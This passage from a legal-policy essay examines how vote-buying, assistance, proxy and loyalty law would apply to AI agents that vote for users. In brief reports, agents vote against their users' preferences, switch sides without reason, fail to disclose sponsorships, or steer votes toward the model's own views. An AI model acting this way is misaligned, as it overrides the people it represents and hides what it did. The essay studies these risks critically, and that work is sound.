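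If a campaign pays an operator to make its agent recommend the campaign's candidate, American vote-buying law probably does not apply, because the voters receive nothing and the manual says that payment for campaign work is lawful. That changes if the operator shares the money with users, for example through a discount for following the recommendation. Similarly, the manual says that people may be paid to collect voter registrations but break the law if they share their pay with the people they register. If the agent casts votes itself, prosecutors could also argue that the campaign is paying the operator to vote.

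British law bans giving money to someone to induce them to procure votes, which could cover the original payment. Read literally, the ban might also cover paying a campaign consultant, so a court would probably require more than ordinary persuasion. An agent that cast votes without asking its users, or hid the payment from them, might meet that requirement. Hidden payments are a realistic danger, since models in the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues often failed to mention the sponsorship.

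In a third case, Ruth's own agent sells her vote. If she told it to find the best price, she and the buyer are both guilty, as they would be without an agent. If she only told it to look after her finances, it might accept $1 for her vote on the ballot measure above because it calculated that she would profit. Ruth would not have knowingly sold anything, and the agent is not a person a court can punish. The buyer is still liable if a human made or authorised the offer, since offering to buy a vote is itself a crime. If another agent made the offer on its own initiative, prosecutors might find nobody with the required intent.

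AI agents have already sold votes to each other in a classroom. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 class in which thirty Stanford students each built an agent from interviews about their political views. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and voted together on three contested shareholder proposals. Each began with 100 tokens and could make public statements and offer or accept tokens for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, software cast the promised vote, and the agent could not back out. The students could read their agents' reasoning but could not stop them.

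One agent sold its vote on every proposal. Another sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. Nobody had told it to do this, but the student felt it had acted as he would have wanted. But one student watched her agent vote against all her preferences and make no deals, and another student's agent changed sides on the issue she cared about most, with no clear reason.

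Many agents also paid others that already agreed with them. The teachers could not tell whether the agents were reasoning badly about strategy or misunderstood majority voting. Such payments can make sense under these rules, because a binding deal stops a supporter from selling to the other side later. They are wasted once binding deals have secured a majority, and the agents showed no sign of understanding this. This was a single run with tokens that were worth nothing outside the class, so it is weak evidence of what agents would do with real money.

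The class was partly a legislature and partly an electorate. The agents traded in a chamber, as legislators do, and all started with the same number of tokens, which weakens the objection that the rich would buy up the votes. But each agent represented one student, who could not vote it out or veto its deals. If millions of AI proxies voted as a legislature, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, lawmakers would have to decide which trades to allow. Swapping votes on issues the users had ranked would be fairly close to logrolling, but selling votes for money would bring back the problem of the $1 offer, which agents could accept in a fraction of a second.

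### Steering without payment or threats

In the last case, the developer secretly changes Ruth's agent so that it favours a candidate. The vote-buying statutes do not apply because the developer pays her nothing for voting, and the intimidation statute does not apply because she is not afraid. But most of the reasons for banning vote-buying still hold. The developer has gained power that its users do not have and can use it at their expense, and their altered votes dilute everyone else's.

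According to the manual, a bribe leaves concrete evidence, the payment itself, while intimidation often has no witnesses except victims who are afraid to testify. A steered voter may not even know she is a victim.

If the agent casts the vote itself, the most promising American offence is voting "more than once" under Section 10307(e), which prosecutors use against people who fill in other people's ballots. The manual describes the key element as voting someone else's ballot without consulting that person or taking their preferences into account. A developer that overrode Ruth's instructions would seem to be doing this.

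Courts disagree about how the law applies when the voter has consented. In *United States v. Salisbury* (1993), the defendant got people to sign absentee ballot forms, told them how to mark the ballots and sometimes marked them herself. The appeals court held that the phrase "votes more than once" was too vague to apply, partly because the signatures might have shown consent. A year later, in *United States v. Cole*, another appeals court upheld a conviction on similar facts. It found that Cole had used the ballots "to vote his will and preferences" instead of the voters' own. A third court later suggested that consent might not matter at all.

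Ruth agreed to let an agent vote for her, so the developer would rely on *Salisbury*. The prosecution would rely on *Cole* and argue that she had agreed only to an agent that followed her views. That argument is strong if she gave the agent an instruction and it did the opposite. The argument is much weaker if she had said nothing about the measure, because the agent did not disregard any stated preference. If the agent only advised her and she marked the ballot herself, the offence probably does not apply, since the developer never voted.

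Another federal law bans casting ballots that the offender knows are materially false under state law. It might also cover an agent that casts votes, but not one that only gives advice. A third makes it a crime to conspire against someone's free exercise of a constitutional right, including the right to vote. Prosecutors used this law against Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The law would therefore be no use against an employee who acted alone in editing a system prompt, as xAI says happened with Grok.

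In Britain, secretly changing how an agent chooses might be an offence in a Glasgow council election but lawful in a parliamentary election in the same city. The 2022 offence covers deception only if it is about election administration, so it probably does not cover lying to voters about how an agent chooses. The older wording in the *Representation of the People Act 1983* fits a secretly altered agent much better, because it covers impeding a voter's free choice by "any fraudulent device or contrivance". That wording now applies only to local elections in Scotland.

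Ruth might instead sue for fraud, as McAferty did. She would have to show that she had relied on a false statement, such as a promise that the agent "votes only according to your views". An operator that had promised nothing, or had reserved a right to use its own judgement, would be harder to sue. Ruth would probably not have to show that she lost money. McAferty had paid nothing to enter the giveaway, but the judge let her claim proceed because she had given up personal information, and an agent's user gives up far more of it.

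Federal wire fraud law is less helpful because it covers schemes to obtain money or property, and a vote is probably neither. Prosecutors might have to argue that the developer obtained subscription fees by deception. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on hidden ideological steering addresses the actual wrong more directly.

A private lawsuit also does little to correct the election result. Ruth could win damages years later, or settle on secret terms, while the candidate who benefited stayed in office. The Wisconsin ruling suggests that voters who never used the agent might be unable to sue. Users whose votes the developer had changed would have a more concrete injury, but the developer would hold the evidence they need.

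Campaign-finance law is most useful when the developer acted with a campaign. American companies may not contribute to federal candidates, and spending that a company coordinates with a campaign counts as a contribution. If a developer adjusted its agents for free at a campaign's request, the work could be an illegal contribution. If the campaign paid for the work, it would have to report the payment, but the public would learn little from a vague entry such as "digital services".

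A developer acting alone has more freedom. Since *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), companies have been able to spend as much as they like on independent support for candidates. They must report spending on messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. If an agent tells Ruth to "vote for Lee", that might count as such a message, but giving Lee's achievements a little more space probably would not. An agent that silently casts her vote for Lee sends no message to anyone. These federal rules concern candidates, leaving ballot measures mostly to the states.

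These gaps arise because each law covers only part of what the developer does. A duty of loyalty to the user would address steering more directly, because it would apply even without a payment or a conspiracy.

### How company law treats bought votes

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is more flexible about shareholder votes. Its courts treated any sale of a vote as illegal until *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a case about Texas International Airlines. The airline wanted to reorganise, but Jet Capital, a large shareholder with the power to block the plan, objected because the plan would leave it with a heavy tax bill. The airline lent Jet Capital about $3.3 million on favourable terms so that it could avoid the bill, and Jet Capital dropped its opposition.

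The court agreed that this was vote-buying, since Jet Capital had received a personal benefit for its vote, but did not treat it as automatically void. It held that a deal meant to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders is illegal, and that any other deal must pass a test of fairness. Here the purpose was to help all the shareholders, and those with no personal stake in the loan had approved it after full disclosure.

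In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), Delaware's Supreme Court reviewed a deal made during a fight for control of the marketing company EMAK. Donald Kurz bought a former employee's shares to gain a majority. The employee could not legally transfer them yet, so he gave Kurz the right to vote them and promised to hand them over later. The court found no improper vote-buying because Kurz had taken on the financial risk of the shares along with the votes, so he would lose money if he voted badly. The votes still did not count, because the deal broke the restriction on transferring the shares.

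In a public election, a buyer cannot take on the voter's interests in this way. Someone who buys Ruth's vote on the school budget cannot also buy her stake in the quality of her local schools. A flat ban on payments therefore suits public votes better, and it spares courts from judging each buyer's purpose. Agents make such a ban more useful because they could sell votes with almost no effort.

Delaware's questions are more useful for steering, which involves no payment to ban. A secretly steered agent completely separates votes from interests, because Ruth lives with the result of a vote the developer chose. *Schreiber* also suggests a way to handle changes that users might accept. Before a vote, an operator could tell users that the new version would give more weight to the long term, show them which of their votes would change, and let them keep the old version. A hidden change would fail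 the same test.

The developer's purpose would be harder to judge, because a slant in an agent's votes may be unintended, or the developer may have noticed it and chosen not to fix it. A rule based mainly on effects would cover both cases, but courts would need a reliable way to measure how an agent's votes differ from its users' wishes.

Such a rule would be easier to apply in companies and in DAOs, some of which already have open markets in votes. In *Crown EMAK*, the court could identify the votes attached to the employee's shares and leave them out of the count. After a secret ballot, even a court that knew a developer had changed 10,000 votes could not identify which ones, and it might have to choose between accepting the result and ordering a new election.

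## Rules on who may help a voter or carry a vote, and a duty of loyalty for AI agents

Laws against bribery and threats apply after someone has done something wrong, and a prosecutor has to prove it. Other election laws work earlier, by barring certain people from helping a voter or carrying a ballot because of their interests or because they already handle other people's votes. If an employer may not help a blind worker vote, nobody has to prove that he pressured her. AI agents are helpers too, so these rules fit them better than bribery law does, but the rules were written for human helpers, who can handle only a limited number of ballots.

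### Who may help a voter

Section 208 of the US Voting Rights Act lets people who need help to vote because they are blind, disabled or unable to read or write get it from "a person of the voter's choice", but not from their employer, an officer of their union or an agent of either. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2025), a federal appeals court decision about Texas, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote that Congress feared employers and unions might influence vulnerable voters. An employer who marked a worker's ballot would also see how she voted.

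Suppose Ruth loses her sight and uses the ballot helper that her union built on Claude. Section 208 gives her no right to have a union officer mark her ballot, but it is unclear how the law applies to software that follows the union's instructions. A court might see the program as a tool, like a screen reader, or as help from the union. Section 208 does not exclude Claude's developer from helping, unless Ruth works for it. Congress excluded people with leverage over the voter, but a developer can change what Ruth's agent recommends without having any leverage over her.

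Texas added its own rules in 2021. A helper at the polls must write down their name, address and relationship to the voter, and whether anyone is paying for the help. The helper must also swear to mark the ballot as the voter directs, not to suggest "by word, sign, or gesture" how to vote, and not to tell anyone how the voter voted. It is a crime to pay someone, or to accept payment, for helping a disabled person with a mail ballot. Texas also bans paid "vote harvesting", which means dealing with voters in person, with their ballots present, to win votes for a particular candidate or measure.

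An agent could keep to the terms of the Texas oath if it only read out the ballot and marked it, but not if Ruth had asked it to pick judges for her, because that would mean suggesting how to vote. The harvesting ban probably does not cover a chatbot, which meets nobody in person. The ban on paid help is harder to apply. If a court treated the software's help as help from the company, a disabled voter who paid for a monthly subscription might be breaking the law.

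Courts have recently given states more room for such rules. A federal judge had blocked the Texas provisions for conflicting with Section 208, but the appeals court reversed him in August 2025. It held that the groups could not challenge the oath and the form, because their fear of prosecution was speculative. It let them challenge the ban on paid help but ruled against them. Judge Duncan reasoned that states already stop candidates, poll watchers and children from helping voters, so Congress cannot have meant the voter's choice to override every state rule. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026, according to Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Texas anti-voting law* (2026). The challengers had argued that the law makes it a crime for a disabled voter to offer a neighbour money for help.

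Arkansas makes it a crime to help more than six voters cast ballots, and its poll workers must keep a list of helpers' names and addresses, as Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Delivers Another Blow to Voting Rights Act* explains. In 2022 an immigrant advocacy group persuaded a judge that the limit violates Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, according to NPR's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026). An appeals court threw out the case in 2025, ruling that private groups have no right to bring it. The court called Section 208 "silent as to 'who can enforce it'", News From The States reports.

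The Supreme Court left that ruling in place on 22 June 2026. WHCP (2026) reported that, as a result, only the Justice Department can sue to enforce Section 208 in seven mainly Midwestern states, not private people or groups.

A dispute is still open over Alabama's 2024 law, which bans payments and gifts for several kinds of help with absentee ballot applications. A judge held that parts of the law violated Section 208 (JURIST, *Federal court blocks Alabama law prohibiting absentee ballot assistance*, 2024). Mississippi and four other states (2024) supported Alabama on appeal, arguing that ballot harvesting risks fraud and "exploits the vulnerable". In December 2025 the appeals court asked Alabama's Supreme Court to interpret what it called "not a very clear law" (Riggall, *11th Circ. Wants Alabama High Court's Help On Voting Law*).

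Both sides in these cases say they are protecting the same voters, and each has a point. A paid helper may be working for a campaign, but strict rules can leave people without help. In an earlier Texas case, Mallika Das, who had limited English, could not complete her ballot because her son was not registered in her county and so was not allowed to interpret it for her. People who lose human helpers may well turn to an AI assistant, and rules meant to keep out helpers with a stake in the election would then send more voters to the few companies that provide these assistants.

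### How many votes one person may carry

Until 2022 a person in Britain could vote as proxy for two other people and any number of close relatives. A government review in 2016 found that this left room for coercion and recommended a limit of two, relatives included. Parliament set the limit at four, according to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Elections Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). No more than two of the four may be based in the UK, according to Lambeth Council's *Voter ID and Elections Act 2022*. Knowingly appointing a proxy who would exceed the limit is an offence. People may hand in at most five postal votes besides their own at a polling station, and campaigners may not handle completed postal votes.

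Limits like these force anyone who wants to control many votes to involve many people. An organiser would need 5,000 proxies to cast 10,000 votes for people living in Britain. Under the Arkansas rule, the organiser would need at least 1,667 helpers for the same number of voters. A developer that changes a model, however, involves only its own staff.

Such a limit would be awkward to apply to AI agents. If each user's copy of an agent counted as a separate proxy, 10,000 copies could each vote for one person, and the limit would achieve nothing. If the developer counted as the proxy, the service could vote for only four users. A cap on each provider's share of all delegated votes would make more sense.

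### Erlam v Rahman

A case from Tower Hamlets, in east London, shows what it takes to prove that someone controlled votes and what a court can do about it. In May 2014 the sitting mayor, Lutfur Rahman, beat Labour's John Biggs by 37,395 votes to 34,143, and four voters asked an election court to overturn the result. Richard Mawrey tried the case for about six weeks, and his judgment, *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015), listed thirteen allegations, including voting in other people's names, postal vote fraud, bribery and false statements about Biggs. In the three that concerned undue influence, the voters said that Rahman's side had threatened Muslims with spiritual harm, intimidated people at polling stations and misled voters into thinking he was the Labour candidate.

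The four had to prove these offences beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. They had a barrister but no solicitors, and gathered much of the evidence themselves, partly from witnesses who spoke no English. But election law helped them by holding a candidate responsible for the people who campaign for him, even if they break the law against his orders. The petitioners also did not have to show that the offences had changed the result. As Mawrey put it, an MP with a majority of 20,000 would lose the seat for arranging a single false vote. Petitioners who cannot connect the wrongdoing to the candidate's team must also show that it was widespread enough to have probably affected the result.

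The court found Rahman guilty, personally and through his campaigners, of bribery, undue influence and false statements about a candidate, as 11KBW's *Local Government Election Court* summarises. It also found cases of postal vote fraud and people voting under other people's names. According to Law and Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and elections updated*, the finding of spiritual influence concerned an item in a newspaper, the *Weekly Desh*, published six days before the election, in which local imams urged Muslims to support Rahman.

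Eleven months after the vote, Mawrey declared the election void instead of trying to correct the count, so the court did not have to work out which of the 37,395 votes were tainted. He also barred Rahman from standing again and ordered him to pay £250,000 in costs. Rahman later asked the High Court to review some but not all of the findings.

Rahman's supporters called the case "a politically-charged stitch up and an anti-democratic coup" in a petition quoted by UK Human Rights Blog's *Spiritual Injury voids Mayor's Election* (2015). Mawrey had already answered the general complaint that unelected judges should not remove elected politicians. He pointed out that Parliament gave judges this job in 1868, over the judges' own protests, because it did not trust politicians to settle election disputes fairly. He added that a candidate who wins by cheating has not been democratically elected. The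 Law Gazette praised the judgment as "painstaking".

The finding of spiritual influence is more open to criticism. *Undue spiritual influence and the permissible interaction of religion and politics* points out that Parliament had carried the old offence from one election law to the next without updating it for modern ideas of freedom. Clergy have political opinions like anyone else, and some believers will want to hear them. Parliament kept the offence in 2022 but limited it to pressure that goes beyond the free expression of opinions.

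The ban on spiritual influence is perhaps the closest that election law has come to punishing someone for misusing a voter's trust. The imams' appeal was public, however, so voters could see who was behind it and ignore it, which users of a steered agent cannot do.

The rule about campaigners could be more useful against steering. If a British candidate knew that an operator was altering its agents to win him votes, and accepted the help, a court might hold him responsible for what the operator did. He would then lose his seat even if nobody could tell how many votes had changed. But this would apply only if the operator had committed an election offence, and secret steering often isn't one. A legal duty of loyalty could cover those cases.

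### The proposed duty

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Ella Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies behind AI agents. The law would treat developers and operators as fiduciaries, who must put another person's interests before their own, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The writers doubt courts would impose it without new legislation, because existing law on agents expects the person represented to have direct control over whoever acts for them, and users don't have that control over developers.

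Under the proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could affect an agent's decisions. They could not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests. They would need consent to use data from an agent's work for anything other than carrying out the user's instructions. They would also need the user's approval before the agent took some high-stakes actions.

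Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough. A user needs time and skill to understand it, and an alternative if she dislikes what she reads. She also cannot see the options that the agent rejected. If an agent books an expensive hotel owned by its operator's partner, she will not learn from a notice about the partnership that a cheaper and better hotel was available.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which includes a similar ban. According to the brief, providers of agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. Agents could not act in ways that benefit their provider "to the detriment of the user". The bill is still a discussion draft and may not become law.

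Both proposals concern consumers, and two of their central ideas fit voting badly. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to act in users' best interests. In an election, that could give an operator an excuse to overrule its users. If Ruth told her agent to oppose a bond measure, the operator could make the agent vote in favour and say that the new schools would be good for her. Overruling her in this way is trusteeship, which moved votes toward the models' own positions in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues. A voting agent should therefore have a duty to vote as the user would choose, even if the company thinks the choice unwise.

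The draft bill's wording has a different weakness, because it depends on whether the provider benefited. An employee who secretly edited a system prompt to help a favourite candidate might only embarrass the company, but Ruth's vote would still have gone to someone she did not choose. For votes, the law should forbid such a change whether or not the provider gains from it.

### What a loyal voting agent would have to do

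A loyal voting agent would need to tell Ruth, before she authorised it, who trained the model, who wrote its instructions, who paid for them, and what it does when she has no stated view. Human helpers in Texas give similar information in four short answers on a form, which is a good example to follow because few people would read ten pages. Some facts matter only for one ballot item. If the developer had given $5 million to the campaign against a measure, Ruth should see this beside the measure, not in the terms of service.

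The agent should also recuse itself on measures that affect its maker. It would not recommend a vote or guess how Ruth would vote, but it could still carry out a clear instruction from her. Suppose a state holds a referendum on a tax on data centres, which AI companies need to run their models. Ruth's agent could mark "yes" if she told it to, but it would have to ask if she had said nothing.

An agent that recused itself by leaving the item blank could help its developer. Say 100,000 users have left the data-centre tax to their agents, and 60% of them would support it. If every agent abstains, supporters lose 60,000 votes and opponents lose 40,000, so the margin moves by 20,000 in the developer's favour. The agent should therefore put the question to its user well before voting closes. Passing the decision to another company's agent would be a poor substitute, since that company would probably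 dislike the tax too.

The limits of recusal are hard to set because a large AI company has some interest in electricity prices, business taxes and almost every seat in Congress. If any interest required recusal, Ruth's agent would hand back most of the ballot. A narrower rule could cover measures that specifically regulate or tax the developer's industry, and any contest in which the developer, the operator or their senior managers have spent money. This rule would miss some conflicts, but it would be clear enough for companies to follow and outsiders to check.

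A recusal rule would not solve the problem if a state supplied its citizens with agents. Every election helps decide who runs the state, so the agents would have very little left to vote on.

The third requirement is that nobody changes the agent's instructions or model without Ruth's consent after she has authorised it. When xAI changed Grok's prompts four times in ten days, a voter who tested it on the first day would have learned little about how it would answer on the last. The operator could freeze the agent during an election and ask Ruth to approve any later version. If a security fix could not wait, the operator could suspend voting by agents until users approved the fix or decided to vote themselves.

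Ruth would have to give this consent herself. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention that users may let agents accept a website's terms and conditions without asking them. An agent with that power could accept its own operator's new terms on Ruth's behalf. Even if the request reached her, she might click "agree" without reading it, as most people do. She would be more likely to notice a message naming the three of her votes that the new version would change.

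Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require approval before certain high-stakes actions, but not before every step, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Casting a vote seems important enough to qualify. Ruth could look over a completed ballot in a minute or two and correct anything that contradicted her views. Her review would not help much in races she knew nothing about, because she would probably approve whatever the agent had picked.

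### Free speech, proof and enforcement

Developers may object that an agent's recommendations are the developers' own speech, which the US Constitution protects. This objection is strong against a law on what chatbots may tell the public about candidates, because a company should be as free as a newspaper to say that it prefers Lee. The objection is weaker once the company has agreed to act for Ruth, because a proxy who votes against her instructions is not just expressing an opinion. Advice to Ruth falls between these two cases, so a law could let the company's agent argue for Lee as long as it told her that this was the company's view and not a prediction of hers.

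American courts have accepted some limits on people who try to influence voters as they vote. In February 2026 an appeals court upheld Texas's ban on paid vote harvesting, which a lower court had struck down as unconstitutional (Phillips 2026). But the ban covers paid, face-to-face efforts to influence voters while they fill in mail ballots, so the ruling is only a rough guide to how courts would treat advice from software.

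Another objection is that steering is too hard to prove. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that users cannot see most breaches and would usually lose too little money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The petitioners in Tower Hamlets had witnesses and ballot papers to examine, but Ruth would have only a list of votes to support her suspicion.

The specific duties above would make her case easier, because company records could prove a breach. A hidden payment, a recommendation on the data-centre tax or an unapproved edit to the system prompt would each count as a breach. She would not have to show why the agent chose one candidate over another, or that the election would have ended differently. Similarly, Genasci Smith and colleagues note that a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade shares already breaches the duty of loyalty under the law, even if the client loses nothing.

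A slant the developer trained into the model before Ruth signed up would be much harder to catch. It might involve no payment or later change, so the records could all be in order. Finding it would require testing many users' agents.

Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, including major departures from users' instructions. They also want agents to carry digital credentials showing whom they act for, which company controls them and what the user has authorised. An agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so it can't be distinguished from her. With separate credentials, an online voting system could detect that an agent had cast the vote, and could refuse one that Ruth had not authorised. Warner's draft would have a federal agency develop such credentials, but it does not yet require companies to use them.

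If the government enforces the duty, it may gain the control over agents' votes that the duty was meant to deny companies. An administration could threaten to drop a developer from the list of trusted providers because its agents often voted for the opposition. The commission's proposed policy on "undisclosed ideological objectives" has already raised this worry.

A duty of loyalty is safer here than a duty of neutrality. Suppose 90% of an operator's users support one party and their agents vote for it. An official enforcing neutrality could call that bias and demand changes, but one enforcing loyalty would have to compare the votes with what the users wanted, and would find nothing wrong. Officials could still abuse their discretion over users who had stated no view, since someone has to decide what a faithful guess at their wishes would be.

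Congress did not specify who could enforce the right it gave voters in Section 208, and after litigation, enforcement in seven states now depends on a federal department. A law on voting agents should therefore expressly let users sue. It should probably let losing candidates sue too, because users may never find out that anything went wrong.

### Loyal agents against stronger ones

Even perfectly loyal agents might not protect people's political power. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI systems take over the work people were needed for. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that even if everyone had a loyal AI agent, companies and governments would have agents too, and could afford to run better ones. Today a person who sues a large company faces human lawyers, whom she can sometimes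 outwit. If she had a cheap agent and the company's agent had far more computing power, she would probably lose.

Companies would also find it easier to coordinate. All of one company's agents can share information and work toward the same goal, while citizens' agents each have different instructions. The essay still argues that personal agents are better than none, but concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to preserving their power.

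Some readers of the essay disagreed. One replied that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Another proposed a parliament run by the government, in which every citizen had an equally powerful agent. That would remove the advantage of money but give one operator control of all the agents.

The argument is weaker for voting than for lawsuits or business deals, because a company has no vote in a public election, however good its agents are. It applies more strongly before the vote, when better agents could help a company draft a ballot measure, lobby to keep another one off the ballot, or write the arguments that Ruth's agent reads when it looks for information. Those arguments could persuade her agent even if it is completely loyal to her.

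Citizens could respond by pooling their agents. A tenants' association might use them to find out what thousands of members want, agree on a position and answer a landlords' campaign point by point. That would give the tenants some of the coordination that companies have. But if the association also wrote the agents' voting instructions, it would be their operator, and its leaders could steer those votes as easily as a company could.

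## Votes cast in blocks by unions, fund managers and proxy advisers

A tenants' association that wrote the voting instructions for its members' agents would control a block of votes, as trade unions did at Labour Party conferences in Britain for most of the twentieth century. Some unions cast a million or more votes each, often without consulting the members they represented. Fund managers now vote their investors' shares in a similar way. Reformers have tried to break up both kinds of block vote, and their remedies are the nearest precedents for limiting how many votes one AI company can control.

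### Voting alike and voting as one

Bloc voting means that many people vote alike, for whatever reason, whereas in a block vote one person or body casts many people's votes as a unit. If 95% of a farmers' association votes against a tax on diesel, the most likely reason is that farmers buy a lot of diesel. If the association's secretary casts all the votes, they will all go the same way even when a third of the farmers disagree.

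The best-known legal test of bloc voting comes from *Thornburg v. Gingles*, a 1986 US Supreme Court decision. Black voters in North Carolina had challenged legislative districts under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bars voting rules that give a racial minority less opportunity than others to elect the candidates it prefers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), challengers had to show that the minority was large and concentrated enough to form a majority in a district, that it was politically cohesive, and that the white majority voted enough as a bloc to usually defeat the minority's candidate.

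Ballots are secret, so experts have to use the totals for small areas to estimate how each racial group voted. They can compare areas where almost everyone is black with areas where almost everyone is white, or fit a line through all the results. For example, a candidate might get 30% in a precinct where 10% of voters are black and the rest are white, and 78% in one where 90% are black. Her share rises by 0.6 points for each extra percentage point of black voters, so her estimated support is 24% among white voters and 84% among black voters. This estimate assumes that people of the same race vote much the same way in both precincts.

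In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), four of the nine Supreme Court justices thought it did not matter why black and white voters supported different candidates. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Court instead required challengers to show racial bloc voting that party loyalty cannot explain. The Louisiana challengers failed this requirement because they had shown that black and white voters consistently supported different candidates but had not controlled for party. The evidence in *Gingles* would still meet it, because most white Democrats there had refused to vote for black Democrats in primaries.

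The ruling also requires evidence that points strongly to intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive is "nearly impossible", because a state can say it drew the map for partisan gain. The 2026 midterms may have reduced the immediate political impact, but an election law expert quoted by Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, expects lasting consequences for minority representation.

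The statistical problem behind the new rule also arises with AI agents. If 95% of one assistant's users voted for the same party, they might already have agreed with that party, and might have chosen the assistant for the same reason. To show control, an analyst would have to compare people with the same views who used different agents, or the same people before and after an update. An agent can also steer its users without making them vote as a block. If it moves 100,000 users from an even split to 52–48, it has changed 2,000 votes, but the users still look like a divided electorate.

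### How much a block can decide

Suppose 997,000 people vote yes or no as if by tossing coins, and one company casts another 3,000 votes together. Each separate voter moves the margin by one vote in either direction, so the margin among them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{997{,}000}$, or about 998 votes. The company decides the result whenever that margin is smaller than 3,000, which is just over three standard deviations. The chance of this is

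$$P\approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{3{,}000}{\sqrt{997{,}000}}\right)-1\approx 0.997$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than $x$ standard deviations above its average. With 0.3% of the votes, the company would decide about 99.7% of such questions. If the same 3,000 people tossed their own coins, they would typically move the margin by only about 55 votes.

The British scientist Lionel Penrose published the idea behind this calculation in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed it independently in 1965. They measured a voter's power as the chance that changing that vote would change the result, if every combination of the other votes were equally likely. For one voter among a million, the chance is about 1 in 1,250.

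Power measured this way can differ greatly from a member's share of the votes. In 1964 the six members of the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a majority needed 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure. The member with 21 votes could never change the result, and the member with 28 had as much power as those with 31.

Real voters may lean towards one side, unlike tossed coins. If each of the separate voters had a 51% chance of voting yes, their expected margin would be nearly 20,000 votes, and a block of 3,000 would almost never change the result. Real voters also respond to the same news, so their votes shift together and margins vary much more than the coin-toss model predicts. If margins varied from one contest to the next with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around a tie, the block would decide about 2.4%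 of contests. That is still a lot of power for a company whose agents vote in hundreds of contests, especially if it can tell from polls which ones will be close.

### The union block vote in the Labour Party

Trade unions and socialist societies founded what became the Labour Party in 1900, and the unions kept most of the votes at its annual conference. A union paid the party a fee for each member it affiliated and received a vote for each one, including members who supported other parties. Its delegation cast all these votes on one side, so a delegation that favoured a motion by 21 to 19 could put a million votes behind it. By the 1980s the unions had about 90% of the conference vote, and a few large ones could usually decide a question together.

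Party policy could change abruptly as a result. In 1960 the conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally, against the wishes of the party leader, Hugh Gaitskell. A year later several large unions changed sides and the conference reversed the decision.

From 1981 the unions also had 40% of the vote for leader and deputy leader, while MPs and local parties shared the rest. In that year's contest for deputy leader, Denis Healey beat Tony Benn by less than one percentage point. The largest union, the Transport and General Workers' Union, had consulted its regions, which leaned towards Healey, but its delegation gave Benn all its votes in the deciding round, about 8% of the total. The public employees' union NUPE had left-wing leaders, but it balloted its members and they preferred Healey. NUPE's votes were enough to decide the contest.

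John Smith, who became Labour leader in 1992, set out to replace this system with "one member, one vote". Under his plan, union members would vote individually for the party leader, and local party members would choose parliamentary candidates in the same way. The conference passed it in September 1993 by about 47.5% to 44.4%. The union MSF opposed the plan and had a block large enough to defeat it, but its delegation narrowly chose to abstain because the same motion contained measures to select more women.

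The unions' share of the conference vote fell to 70% and later to half. A union could now divide its votes among its delegates, though delegations have usually kept voting together. The change was clearer in the leadership election of 1994, when nearly 780,000 members of unions and other affiliated bodies voted individually. Tony Blair won 52% of their votes, John Prescott 28% and Margaret Beckett 19%. Under the old rules, each union would have given its entire vote to one of them.

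Unions still had influence after their members began voting individually. In Labour's 2010 leadership election, Ed Miliband beat his brother David by 1.3 percentage points because of his lead among union members. Several large unions had endorsed him, and some sent out ballot papers together with material promoting him, though many members voted for someone else. In 2014 Labour adopted a single ballot in which every vote counts equally and union members take part only if they sign up.

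An operator of voting agents would have more control than those unions had after 1993, when the unions could decide what was sent with the ballot but members still marked it themselves.

### The two firms that advise shareholders

Shareholders vote on company directors, executive pay and one another's proposals. People who invest through a fund usually leave these votes to its manager, who may hold shares in thousands of companies. Managers therefore buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market.

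American regulators helped to create this duopoly, as Daly (2026) acknowledged in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. Brian Daly runs the division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that oversees investment managers. In 1988 the Department of Labor told pension managers that voting shares was part of their duty to the plan's members, and in 2003 the SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers. Managers came to think they had to vote on everything. In letters it has since withdrawn, the SEC also indicated that managers could avoid conflicts of interest by handing votes to a proxy adviser.

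The duty was reasonable, but most managers found that the cheapest and safest way to meet it was to hire one of two firms. A duty of loyalty for AI operators could have a similar side effect if small operators, worried about lawsuits, all adopted whichever model regulators seemed to trust.

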